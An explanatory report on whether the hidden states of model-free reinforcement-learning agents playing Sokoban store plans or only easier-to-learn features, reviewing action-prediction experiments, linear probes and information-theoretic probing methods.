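# Do the hidden states of model-free agents store plans, or only features that are easier to learn from?

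## What are model-free agents, hidden states and plans?

A model-free agent is a program that learns to act by trial and error, through reinforcement learning, without being given or trained to learn an explicit model of its environment. A classic chess program looks ahead by trying out moves on a simulated board, but a model-free agent has no such simulator. It passes each observation through a neural network, which outputs an action. The numbers the network computes between the observation and the action are its hidden states.

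Those numbers carry some information about what the agent will do later. In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) found that a second network predicts a model-free agent's next five actions moderately better when it is also given the agent's hidden states. They suggested that the agent may store its plans there, or that the hidden states may only re-describe the situation in a form that is easier to learn from than the raw observation. A plan here means a representation of possible future actions that the agent forms, evaluates by their predicted consequences and uses to choose what it does. If the hidden states do store plans, an observer could hope to read what the agent is going to do before it acts, and perhaps change it.

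### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning treats a task as a sequence of steps. At each step the agent is in some *state*, takes an *action*, receives a *reward* (a number) and arrives in a new state. For example, an agent might start in the bottom-left corner of a 3 × 3 grid, with the goal in the top-right corner and an obstacle in the centre. The state is the agent's position, and the actions are up, down, left and right. The rewards can be the ones *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) used on a 32 × 32 grid: 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for stepping on an obstacle and −0.01 for any other step. The episode ends when the agent reaches the goal or steps on an obstacle.

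A *policy* gives a probability to each action in each state. The *return* is the sum of all rewards from now on, with a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less:

$$G_t = R_t + \gamma R_{t+1} + \gamma^2 R_{t+2} + \dots$$

With γ = 0.9, moving up twice and then right twice earns −0.01 − 0.009 − 0.0081 + 0.729, or about 0.70. Moving up once and then right, into the obstacle, earns −0.91.

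The *value* of a state is the return the agent can expect from there if it follows its policy. Suppose the agent has moved up once, its policy on this square is to go up again with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1, and it makes no mistakes afterwards. Going up leads to a return of about 0.79 and going right to −1, so the value of the square is 0.9 × 0.79 − 0.1 × 1, or about 0.61.

Actor-critic training works on a network with two outputs: a policy (the actor) and an estimate of the value (the critic). After the agent has acted, the algorithm compares the return $g_t$ with the critic's estimate $v(s_t)$ and changes the policy's weights in the direction

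$$(g_t - v(s_t))\,\nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t).$$

The second factor is the change in the weights that would make the chosen action more likely, and the first sets the size of that change and whether it is reversed. On the square above, up did better than the estimate by about 0.18, so it becomes more likely, while right fell short by 1.61 and becomes much less likely. The critic's estimate also moves towards the returns the agent received.

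This procedure doesn't reward the agent for predicting the next state or for having a plan. If a plan develops inside the network, it does so because it helped raise returns. But the critic's estimate is a forecast of future reward, so training pushes even an agent that never plans towards features related to the future. It is therefore unsurprising that hidden states help to predict later behaviour, but it is hard to explain why they do.

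### Sokoban

Most of the evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player walks around a warehouse and pushes boxes onto marked target squares. The player can push only one box at a time and cannot pull boxes. A box in a corner can therefore never be moved again, and neither can two boxes side by side against a wall. If any of these boxes is not on a target, the level can no longer be solved, but the game continues.

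Guez and colleagues generated Boxoban, a large set of levels for training agents. Each level is 10 × 10 squares with four boxes and four targets. Their agent receives a reward of 10 for finishing a level, 1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, and −0.01 per step, with a limit of 120 steps. They classed a level as medium if a small trained network failed it ten times in a row, and as hard if a stronger network did.

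*Sokoban is PSPACE-complete* (Culberson, 1997) shows how to build a Sokoban level that imitates any given computer with a finite memory tape, so that the level has a solution exactly when the computer halts and accepts its input. This makes Sokoban PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input. However, the theorem concerns levels of unlimited size. On an 8 × 8 board, four boxes and one player have at most about 38 million arrangements, which an ordinary search program can work through. Boxoban is demanding for a neural network because the network must handle levels it has never seen, with a small, fixed amount of computation per move.

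The game is a good test of planning. An early push can ruin a level many moves later, and the reward for the nearest target can lead an agent to make that push. Memorising solutions does not help much when the test levels are new. The whole board is also visible and the rules involve no chance, so all the uncertainty about how a level will unfold comes from the agent's own choices, which is convenient for anyone trying to predict what the agent will do.

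Solving levels does not prove that an agent plans. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) raise the possibility that an agent might instead rely on many learned rules of thumb that produce the same moves as planning would.

### Activations, layers and channels

Each layer of a neural network multiplies the numbers it receives by learned *weights*, adds them up, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes on the results, called *activations*. The weights stay fixed after training, while the activations change with each new observation. In this report, "hidden state" means all the activations inside the agent's network while it chooses an action. Papers on recurrent networks often use the term more narrowly, for only the activations carried over to the next time step.

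Agents that play on grids mostly use convolutional layers. Such a layer slides the same small block of weights, called a kernel, across the whole board, so it treats every square alike. It outputs a stack of grids, called *channels*, each with one number per square. One channel might be high wherever there is a box and low everywhere else. A layer with 32 channels on an 8 × 8 board outputs 32 numbers for each square, or 2,048 in total.

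A *feed-forward* network passes information once from input to output and keeps no activations for the next observation. A *recurrent* network keeps some of its activations and feeds them back in at the next step. A recurrent agent could therefore work out a plan at one step and follow or improve it at the next, while a feed-forward agent would have to work out the plan again before every move.

### Four agents

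Chung and colleagues compared four agents, which they sorted into three classes. Explicit planning agents search in a world model, a learned imitation of the environment. Implicit planning agents have no world model or built-in search but behave as if they planned. Non-planning agents also lack both, and do not behave as if they planned.

MuZero is an explicit planner whose designers wrote its search procedure by hand. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes a model with three parts. A representation function turns past observations into an internal state. A dynamics function takes an internal state and a hypothetical action, and predicts the reward and the next internal state. A prediction function estimates a policy and a value for each internal state. Before each real move, MuZero uses this model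 to run a Monte Carlo tree search, which extends a tree of possible futures along promising lines of action and updates its estimates as it goes. The more often the search has visited a first move, the more likely MuZero is to play it. In Go, chess and shogi, MuZero ran 800 simulations per search. For Sokoban, Chung and colleagues ran 100 and replaced the original world model with one that predicts the visible board, so anyone can read MuZero's plan as a list of moves and predicted boards.

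Thinker is also an explicit planner, but it has to learn how to use its model. *Thinker* (Chung, Anokhin and Krueger, 2023) makes the world model part of the environment. Before each real step, the agent usually gets 19 imaginary ones, in which its actions go to the model and have no effect on the game. At each imaginary step, it picks an action and decides whether to return to the current position and try something else. It then sees the model's predictions, along with summaries such as the best and average return of the action sequences tried so far. Imaginary steps earn no reward. The agent could ignore the model if it were useless, but in Sokoban it clearly uses it. An actor-critic agent with the model solved 94.5% of levels within 50 million frames, compared with 56.7% for the same algorithm without it.

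The debate centres on the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), an agent that Guez and colleagues designed to test whether ordinary network parts could learn to plan without any planning machinery. It is built from ConvLSTMs, which are convolutional layers with a memory and learned gates that control how much old content to keep and how much new content to write. The usual version, DRC(3,3), stacks three of these layers. An encoder first converts the picture of the board into channels. The three layers then process these in order, and the network runs the whole stack three times, with the same weights, before it outputs a move. Each run is called a *tick*. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) count this as nine layers of sequential computation per move. The first tick of the next move starts from the memory left by the last tick of the previous one.

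The DRC preserves the layout of the board, since every channel has one number per square. Its recurrent layers use 3 × 3 kernels, so convolution alone moves information one square per layer. Guez and colleagues added a shortcut that sends each channel's average and maximum to every square at once.

Guez and colleagues judged whether the agent was an implicit planner by its behaviour. The clearest sign of planning was that trained DRC agents solved about 5% more medium levels when the experimenters made them stand still for some steps at the start, which gave them more ticks of computation on the same board. A simpler recurrent network without the convolutional layout did not improve with the extra steps.

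The fourth agent, IMPALA, shares its name with a training method. *IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) introduced a way of running actor-critic training on many machines at once. Many copies of the agent play while a central learner updates the weights, and the method corrects for the copies always lagging slightly behind the learner. Guez and colleagues trained their DRC agents with the same method. As the name of an agent, IMPALA means a more conventional network trained this way. Chung and colleagues used the large version, which has 15 convolutional layers, but left out its recurrent part, so their IMPALA agent is purely feed-forward and has no memory.

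Chung and colleagues class the large IMPALA network as non-planning. This label deserves some caution because it describes how such agents usually behave and isn't based on inspecting the inside of the network. It also depends on how long the agent is trained. In Sokoban tests by Guez and colleagues, DRC(3,3) solved 80% of test levels after 20 million steps, while a feed-forward residual network of the same broad type as the large IMPALA network solved 14%. After a billion steps, they solved 99% and 96%. Chung and colleagues trained their agents for 25 million steps, close to the point where the gap was widest.

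The name DRC(3,3) also covers several separately trained networks. Bush and colleagues trained theirs on an 8 × 8 board in symbolic form for 250 million steps, ten times as long as Chung and colleagues did. Taufeeque and colleagues analyzed the internals of a network from *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), which plays on 10 × 10 images. Findings about one of these networks very probably tell us something about the others, but nobody later examined the internals of the agent whose actions Chung and colleagues predicted.

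### Linear probes

The most common tool for looking inside is the linear probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read one chosen property from a network's activations while leaving the network itself alone. For each possible answer *k* the probe has a list of weights $w_k$. It multiplies each activation by the matching weight and adds up the products,

$$l_k = w_k \cdot g,$$

where *g* is the list of activations. The answer with the highest score wins.

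Bush and colleagues, for instance, tested whether the DRC represents where boxes will go. For every square, they trained a probe to predict whether the agent would next push a box off it up, down, left or right, or never push one off it. They got the correct answers by letting the agent play the level to the end, and gave the probe the activations from an earlier step. The smallest probe uses only the 32 activations at the square, so with five possible answers it has 160 weights.

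Bush and colleagues used a probe this small because it can do very little computation of its own. A large network might have worked out from the boxes' positions where they were likely to go, and a good score would then have been better evidence about that network than about the agent. Even a linear probe can learn some regularities, such as that boxes rarely move into walls, so they trained a second set of probes on the raw observation to measure how much of the score a probe could reach without the agent.

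## What did the action-prediction experiments find, and why do two explanations fit?

Chung and colleagues wanted to forecast what an agent will do while there is still time to stop it, for example before a self-driving car runs a red light to save time. A copy of the car's policy is not enough to foresee this, because the policy gives an action for each state and nobody knows yet which states the car will be in. So the researchers trained separate networks, called predictors, to forecast an agent's later behaviour from its current situation. They measured how much the forecasts improved when the predictor also received part of the agent's inner state. By inner state, they mean all the computation that leads to the current action.

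### The two prediction tasks

At step *t*, the predictor receives the current state $S_t$ and the action $A_t$ that the agent has just chosen. In the action prediction task, it estimates the probabilities of the five actions after that:

$$P(A_{t+1}, A_{t+2}, \dots, A_{t+5} \mid S_t, A_t).$$

A forecast counts as correct only if all five actions are right, so a predictor that got each action right 83% of the time, with independent errors, would make a correct forecast only about 40% of the time.

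For the event prediction task, Chung and colleagues painted a random empty square blue in each level. The predictor estimated the probability that the agent would stand on this square within five steps. The blue square works like any other empty square and does not affect the reward.

An agent can reach at most five new squares in five steps, so it usually misses the blue one, and a predictor that always answered "no" would usually be right. Chung and colleagues therefore scored this task by F1, which combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are correct) with recall (the share of actual visits that the predictor caught):

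$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

Suppose the agent visits the blue square in 12 test cases, and the predictor answers "yes" ten times, six of them correctly. Its precision is 0.6, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 score is about 0.55. A predictor that always answers "no" has an F1 score of zero because it identifies none of the visits.

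Chung and colleagues trained three agents with each of the four algorithms, each for 25 million transitions (steps of play). They then had each trained agent play by always taking its most probable action, and recorded 50,000 transitions for training predictors, 10,000 for deciding when to stop the training and 10,000 for testing. They trained predictors on 1,000, 2,000, 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 and all 50,000 transitions, and tested them on levels that the predictors had not seen. Three predictors for each agent gave nine runs per algorithm.

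### What the predictors received

The full inner state would be very large and much of it might be useless, so Chung and colleagues chose one part of it for each agent.

| Agent | What the predictor received besides the current state and action |
|---|---|
| MuZero | The most visited line of play from its search, as a list of predicted boards, actions and rewards |
| Thinker | Every line of play it tried in its imaginary steps, with the summaries of its search |
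| DRC | The hidden states of its recurrent layers at every tick |
| IMPALA | The output of the last convolutional layer |

They chose the last convolutional layer of IMPALA as a compromise. Earlier layers may still be processing the picture, while later ones may contain only what the network needs for the current action and value.

They compared each of these predictors with a baseline predictor given only the current state and action. In both cases, a small convolutional network compressed the picture of the board into 128 numbers and attached the action. A similar network processed the hidden states of the DRC and IMPALA, with less compression. A three-layer transformer, a type of network that combines the items of a sequence, then turned these summaries into a prediction. The sequence had five items for the DRC (the current state and four sets of hidden states, from ticks 0 to 3) and two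 for IMPALA. Tick 0 is presumably the memory left over from the previous move.

### Results

Access to the explicit planning agents' plans made their actions much easier to predict. With 50,000 training transitions, MuZero's plan raised accuracy from 40% to 87%. Thinker's plan gave a similar gain, and the plans also greatly improved event prediction for both agents.

This is not very surprising, because MuZero's plan is already a list of moves. The predictor can copy most of its answer from the list and only has to learn when MuZero will do something else. MuZero sometimes departs from the list because its next search may find something better. Thinker also tends to follow its plans. Chung and colleagues introduced Thinker with an example in which it imagined four ways of pushing boxes towards targets and then followed the third for its next five real moves.

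The results for the two model-free agents, the DRC and IMPALA, are harder to interpret. Chung and colleagues report that both agents' hidden states moderately improved action prediction, but they plot these gains without giving numbers. Neither agent's hidden states improved event prediction.

Chung and colleagues had expected MuZero and Thinker to be the easiest to predict from their inner states, because people can usually read these agents' plans. They expected the DRC to come next, with its plans hidden in its activations, and IMPALA to come last, since it would have no plans and its hidden layers might only describe the current state more compactly. On their conference slides, they say that the results fit this ranking, and they call the gain for IMPALA "minimal" instead of moderate.

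The choice of word matters because, if IMPALA's hidden layer hardly helped, the DRC's hidden states would seem to hold something that ordinary learned features lack, and a plan would be a natural candidate. If both agents' hidden states helped to a similar degree, ordinary features might account for both gains. It is hard to tell from the error bars which is the case, because the paper's text describes them as the standard deviation across three predictors, while the figure caption describes them as two standard errors across nine runs.

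Even a clear difference between the DRC and IMPALA would be hard to attribute to planning. The two agents play differently, so their predictors had to forecast different behaviour. The DRC learns Sokoban much faster than a feed-forward network does, and an agent that has ruined a level and is walking back and forth may be much easier to predict than one still solving it.

### Two explanations for the gain

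Chung and colleagues state their two possible explanations for the gain as follows:

- **The plan explanation:** the agents store plans in their learned representations, and these plans carry information about future actions.
- **The easier-features explanation:** the hidden states contain a representation of the situation that is easier to learn from than the raw state.

Suppose a box is three squares to the left of a target, with a clear path between them, and the player is standing behind the box. The agent may have compared several ways of continuing, chosen to push this box to the right, and marked the squares along the box's route. A predictor could then read the next moves from those marks. Or the agent may have computed only that the box is free to move, that it is close to a target, and that the player is on the correct side of it. None of these facts refers to a future action, but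 a predictor given them could still learn quickly that the agent nearly always pushes the box in such a situation. A predictor given only the picture would first have to learn what boxes, walls and targets are and how they relate.

The second explanation is plausible partly because the predictors had so little data. Each agent had learned from 500 times as many transitions as there were in the largest predictor training set. Its hidden layers contain what it learned, including anything about recognising useful arrangements on the board. A predictor with 50,000 examples should benefit from access to those layers whether or not the agent was planning.

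The experiment compares a predictor that is given the agent's hidden states with one that is not. If the first predicts better, the hidden states contained something it could use. Both explanations imply this result. If IMPALA really doesn't plan, the improvement from its hidden states is a reason to take the easier-features explanation seriously, but it does not show that the DRC's improvement has the same cause. The DRC could also have both useful features and a plan.

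Chung and colleagues also varied which hidden states the predictor received. For the DRC, using the hidden states from all ticks gave similar results to using only those from the last tick. This would be expected whether the agent improves a plan or refines a description of the board from tick to tick, since in either case the last version would make the earlier ones redundant. For IMPALA, action prediction was similar whether the predictor received the outputs of all three residual blocks (the groups of layers that make up its convolutional network) or only the output of the last block.

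They concluded that choosing between the explanations would require interpreting the inner states and the parts of the network that compute them, which they left to future work. Bush and colleagues later did part of this by probing a DRC.

### Why the hidden states did not help with the blue square

Chung and colleagues suspect that the DRC and IMPALA ignore the blue square because it has no effect on their reward. Training pushes an agent to represent whatever helps it earn more reward, such as walls, boxes and targets, and tracking the colour of an empty square doesn't help.

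Both explanations are compatible with this. A plan for solving the level has to include where the boxes should go, but it doesn't need to include the blue square. A compact description of the board, if learned from reward alone, would also omit the square. The explicit planners differ because Chung and colleagues trained the planners' world models to reproduce the whole picture, including the blue square. MuZero's plan therefore shows the blue square along with the player's predicted positions, so the predictor can detect whether the player lands on it.

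However, the missing blue square cannot be the whole reason for the failure, because the predictor always receives the current state too, and the blue square is visible there. Sokoban involves no chance, so the current state, the action just chosen and the four actions after it determine where the agent will stand during the next five steps. Hidden states that make those actions easier to predict should therefore, in principle, make the event easier to predict too, whether they contain a plan or only useful features.

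The predictor probably could not learn to combine the two sources of information. It would have had to work out the agent's route from the hidden states, find the blue square in a separately compressed picture and compare the two, and to learn this from data in which visits to the blue square were fairly rare. A result from the tests on IMPALA fits this explanation, because event prediction became slightly better when the predictor received all three residual blocks. Chung and colleagues think this happened because the lower blocks still encode the blue square. The picture already showed the square, so the improvement may have come from receiving the same information in a form that was easier to use.

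The result on the blue square is therefore only weak evidence that the DRC has no stored route. It is better evidence that monitoring an agent through its hidden states has a practical limit, because the agent may have no reason to represent something an observer cares about. Chung and colleagues point out that this could be dangerous when a reward function omits something important.

### Simulating the agent instead

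Another way to predict an agent is to simulate it, which doesn't require reading its hidden states. Chung and colleagues trained a world model alongside each DRC and IMPALA agent. The agents never used these models to choose actions. To make a forecast, the researchers started the model from the current state, let the agent act in it for five steps, and gave the resulting sequence of states and actions to the predictor. One simulated run was enough because both the model and the agent's choices were deterministic.

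On their slides, Chung and colleagues compare the two approaches to ways of studying an animal. Using inner states is like recording the animal's neural activity to find out what it is planning, while simulation is like putting it in an artificial copy of its environment and watching what it does.

With simulation, the predictors for the DRC and IMPALA in Sokoban became more accurate than those that received the plans of MuZero and Thinker, and they also predicted visits to the blue square very well. The world model was almost perfect, so the agents behaved in it nearly as they did in the real game. But simulation would work equally well for an agent that plans and for one that follows rules of thumb, so its success doesn't favour either explanation of the hidden states. It does show that the agents' next moves were far from random, since one could compute them almost exactly by running the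 agent in a good model. The baseline predictor did worse because it had to learn to predict the moves without the agent or the model.

Chung and colleagues then made accurate modelling difficult in three ways:

- They made the world model much smaller, cutting the number of channels in its recurrent part from 128 to 32. It then sometimes predicted that a box would pass through a wall, and the blue square disappeared from its predictions.
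- They replaced 25% of the agent's actions, at random, with doing nothing. The model could not represent chance, and the player gradually faded from the predicted pictures.
- They displayed the player at a random position within one step of its true position. The player then vanished from the predictions altogether, and all four agents became bad at the game.

Action-prediction accuracy generally fell more when DRC and IMPALA were predicted from simulations than when MuZero and Thinker were predicted from their plans. Chung and colleagues attribute the difference to how the model is used. A search can still find good moves when the predicted boards are wrong, as long as the model predicts rewards and values well. But a simulated agent has to react to those boards, which may be unlike any it saw in training. The results for event prediction were mixed.

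These tests provide limited evidence about model-free agents because they change both the agent and the method. They compare plans from MuZero and Thinker with simulations of the DRC and IMPALA, but leave out the latter two agents' hidden states. A smaller world model would not affect those hidden states, since neither agent uses the model. Chung and colleagues also trained only one agent per algorithm in each of these settings because of the computation required.

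Simulation also requires a model that can predict the same kind of input that the agent receives. This is manageable for a small Sokoban board, but it would be much harder for the camera images of a self-driving car. Hidden states are available wherever the agent runs, so it would be useful to know how to read them.

All of these results come from one game and four algorithms, a limitation that Chung and colleagues acknowledge. They also used one predictor design and at most 50,000 training transitions throughout, and the size of the gain may depend heavily on both. A larger predictor, or one trained on much more data, might learn to extract from the raw board what this one found only in the hidden states. How far the gap could close also depends on whether the agent has a memory, because without one, its hidden states can't contain anything that is missing from the current observation.

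## Can a hidden state tell more about future actions than the observation does?

It depends on whether the agent has a memory. The IMPALA agent that Chung and colleagues trained has none, so its hidden layer depends only on the current board, and a predictor could in principle work out from the board anything that layer contains. The DRC has a memory, so its hidden states can hold information that the current board doesn't show. Chung and colleagues don't draw this distinction, but it follows from the setup they describe.

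### An agent without a memory

At step *t*, IMPALA computes its hidden layer $h_t$ from the board $S_t$ alone, so $h_t = \phi(S_t)$ for some fixed function φ. In the prediction experiments the agent always took its most probable action, so the board also determines the action $A_t$. Sokoban involves no chance, so the board and the action determine the next board, which determines the next action, and so on through all five actions that the predictor has to forecast.

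Information theory gives a compact way to say this. The entropy $H(Y)$ measures the uncertainty about *Y* in bits, and $H(Y \mid X)$ is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows *X*. The mutual information is the difference between them, $I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$. According to the data-processing inequality, computing on data cannot add information about anything else:

$$I(\phi(S_t); Y) \le I(S_t; Y).$$

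Here *Y* stands for the five later actions. The board already leaves no uncertainty about them, so the hidden layer has nothing to add:

$$I(h_t; Y \mid S_t) = H(Y \mid S_t) - H(Y \mid S_t, h_t) = 0 - 0 = 0.$$

If the agent sampled its actions from its policy, the board would no longer determine them. The hidden layer would still add no information about them, because anyone with the board and the network's weights can compute that layer.

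*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) makes the same argument about language models. It proves, under a mild assumption, that BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself does.

If IMPALA's hidden layer improves predictions, it therefore does so because it makes future actions easier to predict. The simulation results fit this, since the simulated runs that predicted IMPALA's moves well started from the same board that the baseline predictor saw.

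None of this shows that IMPALA has no plan. A feed-forward network could compute a plan in its intermediate layers. The plan would still be a function of the board, but a predictor that read it from the hidden state wouldn't have to compute it. Without memory, the agent would have to recompute the plan before every move, but if it did so consistently, it would act as if it had stored the plan.

### An agent with a memory

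A recurrent agent computes its hidden state from the current board and its previous hidden state, $h_t = \phi(h_{t-1}, S_t)$. Two histories can lead to the same board but leave the agent with different hidden states, so it may act differently.

At least sometimes, the DRC's hidden state contains information about its future actions that the observation doesn't. Guez and colleagues found that the agent solves some extra levels if it first has to stand still for a few steps. Standing still doesn't change the board, so in those levels the agent must have played different moves from the same board because its hidden state was different. Those moves can't be reliably predicted from the board alone.

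The purpose of memory is less obvious when the whole board is visible. *Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) shows that model-free training requires an agent's internal representation to preserve only the information that determines the best achievable return for each action. In Sokoban, the current board fixes those returns, apart from the effect of the step limit, so an ideal agent could forget everything else. A real agent with only a few ticks per move may still benefit from keeping the results of earlier computation, such as which box to push first. So if the DRC's hidden states do add information, much of it is probably about the agent itself, which makes the DRC a better place than IMPALA to look for a plan that persists.

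The added information doesn't have to be a plan, though. A record of the last few moves would also help predict future actions. If the agent has been walking right along a corridor, it will probably continue, even if it has no representation of where it is going.

A fairer test would give the baseline predictor all the boards the DRC has seen in the level. If the DRC starts every level with the same empty memory, those boards determine its hidden state. The hidden state then again adds no information, and any remaining gain comes from features that are easier to learn from. Chung and colleagues gave their baseline only the current board and action, so their gain for the DRC may come partly from information about the past and partly from easier features. Their gain for IMPALA can only come from easier features.

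### Two toy examples

Suppose an agent sees four lamps, each on or off with equal probability. A few steps later it turns left if an odd number of them were on, and right otherwise. One of its hidden units stores whether that number is odd.

The lamps together determine the turn, but the agent goes left in exactly half of the cases whether any given lamp is on or off. A linear probe can only add up weighted evidence from the separate lamps, so ordinary training, which penalises it for giving the true answer a low probability, drives all its weights to zero. The probe then predicts left with probability 0.5 every time and is right 50% of the time. Weights set by hand could do somewhat better, since the rule "left if at least three lamps are on" is correct for 11 of the 16 combinations. The same kind of probe on the hidden unit is right 100% of the time.

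A more flexible predictor could learn the rule from the lamps, but it might need many examples. If it memorised combinations, four lamps would be easy, but twenty lamps have more than a million combinations. 50,000 training examples would cover at most 5% of them.

In the second example, an agent stands at a junction in a maze from which two equally long corridors lead to the goal. It goes left if it entered the maze by the upper door and right if it entered by the lower one, and it uses each door half the time. The agent sees the same picture at the junction in both cases, but one hidden unit stores which door the agent used.

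| | Linear probe on the observation | Best possible predictor from the observation | Linear probe on the hidden unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamps | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Junction | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Linear probes alone could not distinguish the two examples, because in both their accuracy would rise from 50% on the observation to 100% on the hidden state. With the lamps, the agent has done a computation that a linear probe cannot do. At the junction, it has remembered something that is missing from the observation, so no probe could recover it from the observation, even with unlimited data and computing power. IMPALA's hidden layer can only be like the lamp example, while the DRC's hidden states could be like either.

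### Usable information

Mutual information treats the lamps and the hidden unit as equally informative, because it assumes an observer who can compute anything. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replaced this observer with a limited one. They begin by choosing a *predictive family* $\mathcal{V}$, the set of predictors that the observer is allowed to use, for example all linear probes. The remaining uncertainty about *Y* is then the average loss of the best predictor in the family:

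$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[x](y)\right],$$

where $f[x](y)$ is the probability that predictor *f* gives to the true answer *y* after seeing *x*. Usable information is the amount by which *X* reduces this uncertainty:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X).$$

The symbol ∅ means that the predictor sees nothing. If the family contains every possible function, usable information is the same as mutual information.

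Linear probes can extract zero bits of usable information about the turn from the four lamps and one bit from the hidden unit. The agent's computation created this usable information, although by the data-processing inequality it could not have created mutual information. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with an encrypted message. An observer with unlimited computing power learns as much from the encrypted text as from the plain text, but other observers learn much more if the message is decrypted first.

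Predicting an agent's actions requires one more step, because the predictor has the board anyway. What matters is how much the hidden state adds to it. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, defined this as

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(h \to Y \mid S) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid S) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid S, h).$$

With linear probes, this quantity is one bit in both toy examples. When any predictor is allowed, it falls to zero for the lamps but stays at one bit for the junction. An experimenter could therefore try to tell the cases apart by repeating the comparison with increasingly powerful predictors.

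Chung and colleagues made a comparison close to this definition, although they measured accuracy instead of loss. Unlike comparing the board alone with the hidden states alone, their comparison doesn't penalize the hidden states for leaving out what the board already shows, such as the blue square.

### What learning curves can show

Usable information is defined by the best predictor in the family, however many examples it takes to find that predictor. As Hewitt and colleagues point out, it therefore doesn't measure how quickly a predictor learns. The easier-features explanation is a claim about learning speed, so usable information alone can't test it.

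Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure the speed of learning as the length of a message. Alice and Bob both have a list of inputs, such as hidden states, but only Alice has the correct answers, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. She sends the first few answers without any compression. Both of them then train the same predictor on those answers. Alice uses its forecasts to compress the next block, they train again on everything sent so far, and so on. An answer to which the predictor gave probability *p* costs $-\log_2 p$ bits, so good forecasts make the message short. With *K* possible answers and blocks that end after $t_1, t_2, \dots, t_S$ examples, the total is

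$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right),$$

where $\theta_i$ are the predictor's weights after training on the first $t_i$ examples.

Suppose Alice has 1,000 turns from the agent with the lamps, and sends the first 10 uncompressed, at one bit each. If the predictor's inputs are readings of the hidden unit, it might give the correct turn a probability of 0.9 after those 10 examples and 0.99 after 100. The next 90 turns would then take about 14 bits and the last 900 about 13, for a total of 37 bits including the first 10. If the inputs are the lamps, the predictor might learn nothing from the first 10 examples but find the rule by the hundredth, for a total of 10 + 90 + 13 = 113 bits. Both predictors end up equally accurate, and the difference in length comes entirely from how soon they reached that accuracy. A message based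 on the observation at the junction would take the full 1,000 bits.

This makes the message length a summary of the learning curve, which plots a predictor's performance against the number of training examples. Chung and colleagues produced such curves by training predictors on six amounts of data, from 1,000 to 50,000 transitions, but they don't discuss what the shape of the gap implies for their two explanations. Their smallest training set would be too large for the first block of a description-length measurement. Voita and Titov began with 0.1% of their data, which would be 50 transitions here, and most of the advantage from a very easy feature might appear before the first thousand. Each block would also need to contain whole levels, because neighbouring transitions have nearly the same board and share four of their five target actions.

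The gap between the two curves could develop in several ways:

- **It closes as the data grow.** The board contained what the predictor needed, and the hidden states only let it learn faster.
- **It remains.** For IMPALA, this would mean that the baseline still can't do the necessary computation, because it is too small or has too little data. For the DRC, the hidden states might also contain information about the past.
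- **It widens.** The predictor probably needs many examples to learn how to read the hidden states, while the baseline has stopped improving.
- **There is none at any size.** The hidden states give this predictor nothing it can use. They may still contain a plan in a form that it cannot read.

Given a large enough predictor and enough data, the gap for IMPALA must eventually close whether or not the agent plans. Any planning it does is a function of the board, and the predictor can learn to imitate that function. The gap would also close for the DRC if the agent could have worked out its plan afresh from the current board. A closing gap is therefore not evidence against a plan, even if it shows that the hidden states contain only what was on the board. Only the speed at which the gap closes is informative, and both explanations predict that the hidden states will help early on.

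A large early advantage is not evidence of a plan either. In *Analyzing the Hidden Activations of Deep Policy Networks*, McInroe, Spurrier and colleagues (2021) trained agents to pick up an object with a simulated robotic gripper. Some agents learned from camera images, and others from a short code that a separate network computed from each image. That network had already been trained to clean up noisy images, using 10,000 pictures taken while the gripper moved at random. None of the pictures came from a competent agent, so the code could not contain an agent's plan. When the object was always in the same place, agents using the code succeeded almost every time after 10,000 episodes, while those using images succeeded about 20% of the time. When the object's position varied, the first group reached nearly 40% and the second hardly learned the task. The two groups also had different kinds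 of policy network, and the task was to learn a policy, not to forecast one. Even so, a compact description of the scene can speed up learning by far more than the "moderate" gains that Chung and colleagues reported.

### Checks on the probe

A probe may score well because of what the hidden states contain or because of what the probe itself learns. The controls for separating these explanations come mostly from research on language models, where linguists' labels for each word provide a convenient test.

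In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, a language model. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same probes to predict those labels instead. A probe can only succeed at this by recognising each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies *selectivity*. A linear probe got 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network got 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network matched the linear probe on parts of speech, but it could have done so largely by memorising. When Hewitt and Liang cut the network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, its selectivity rose to 16.6 points and its accuracy on parts of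 speech hardly changed.

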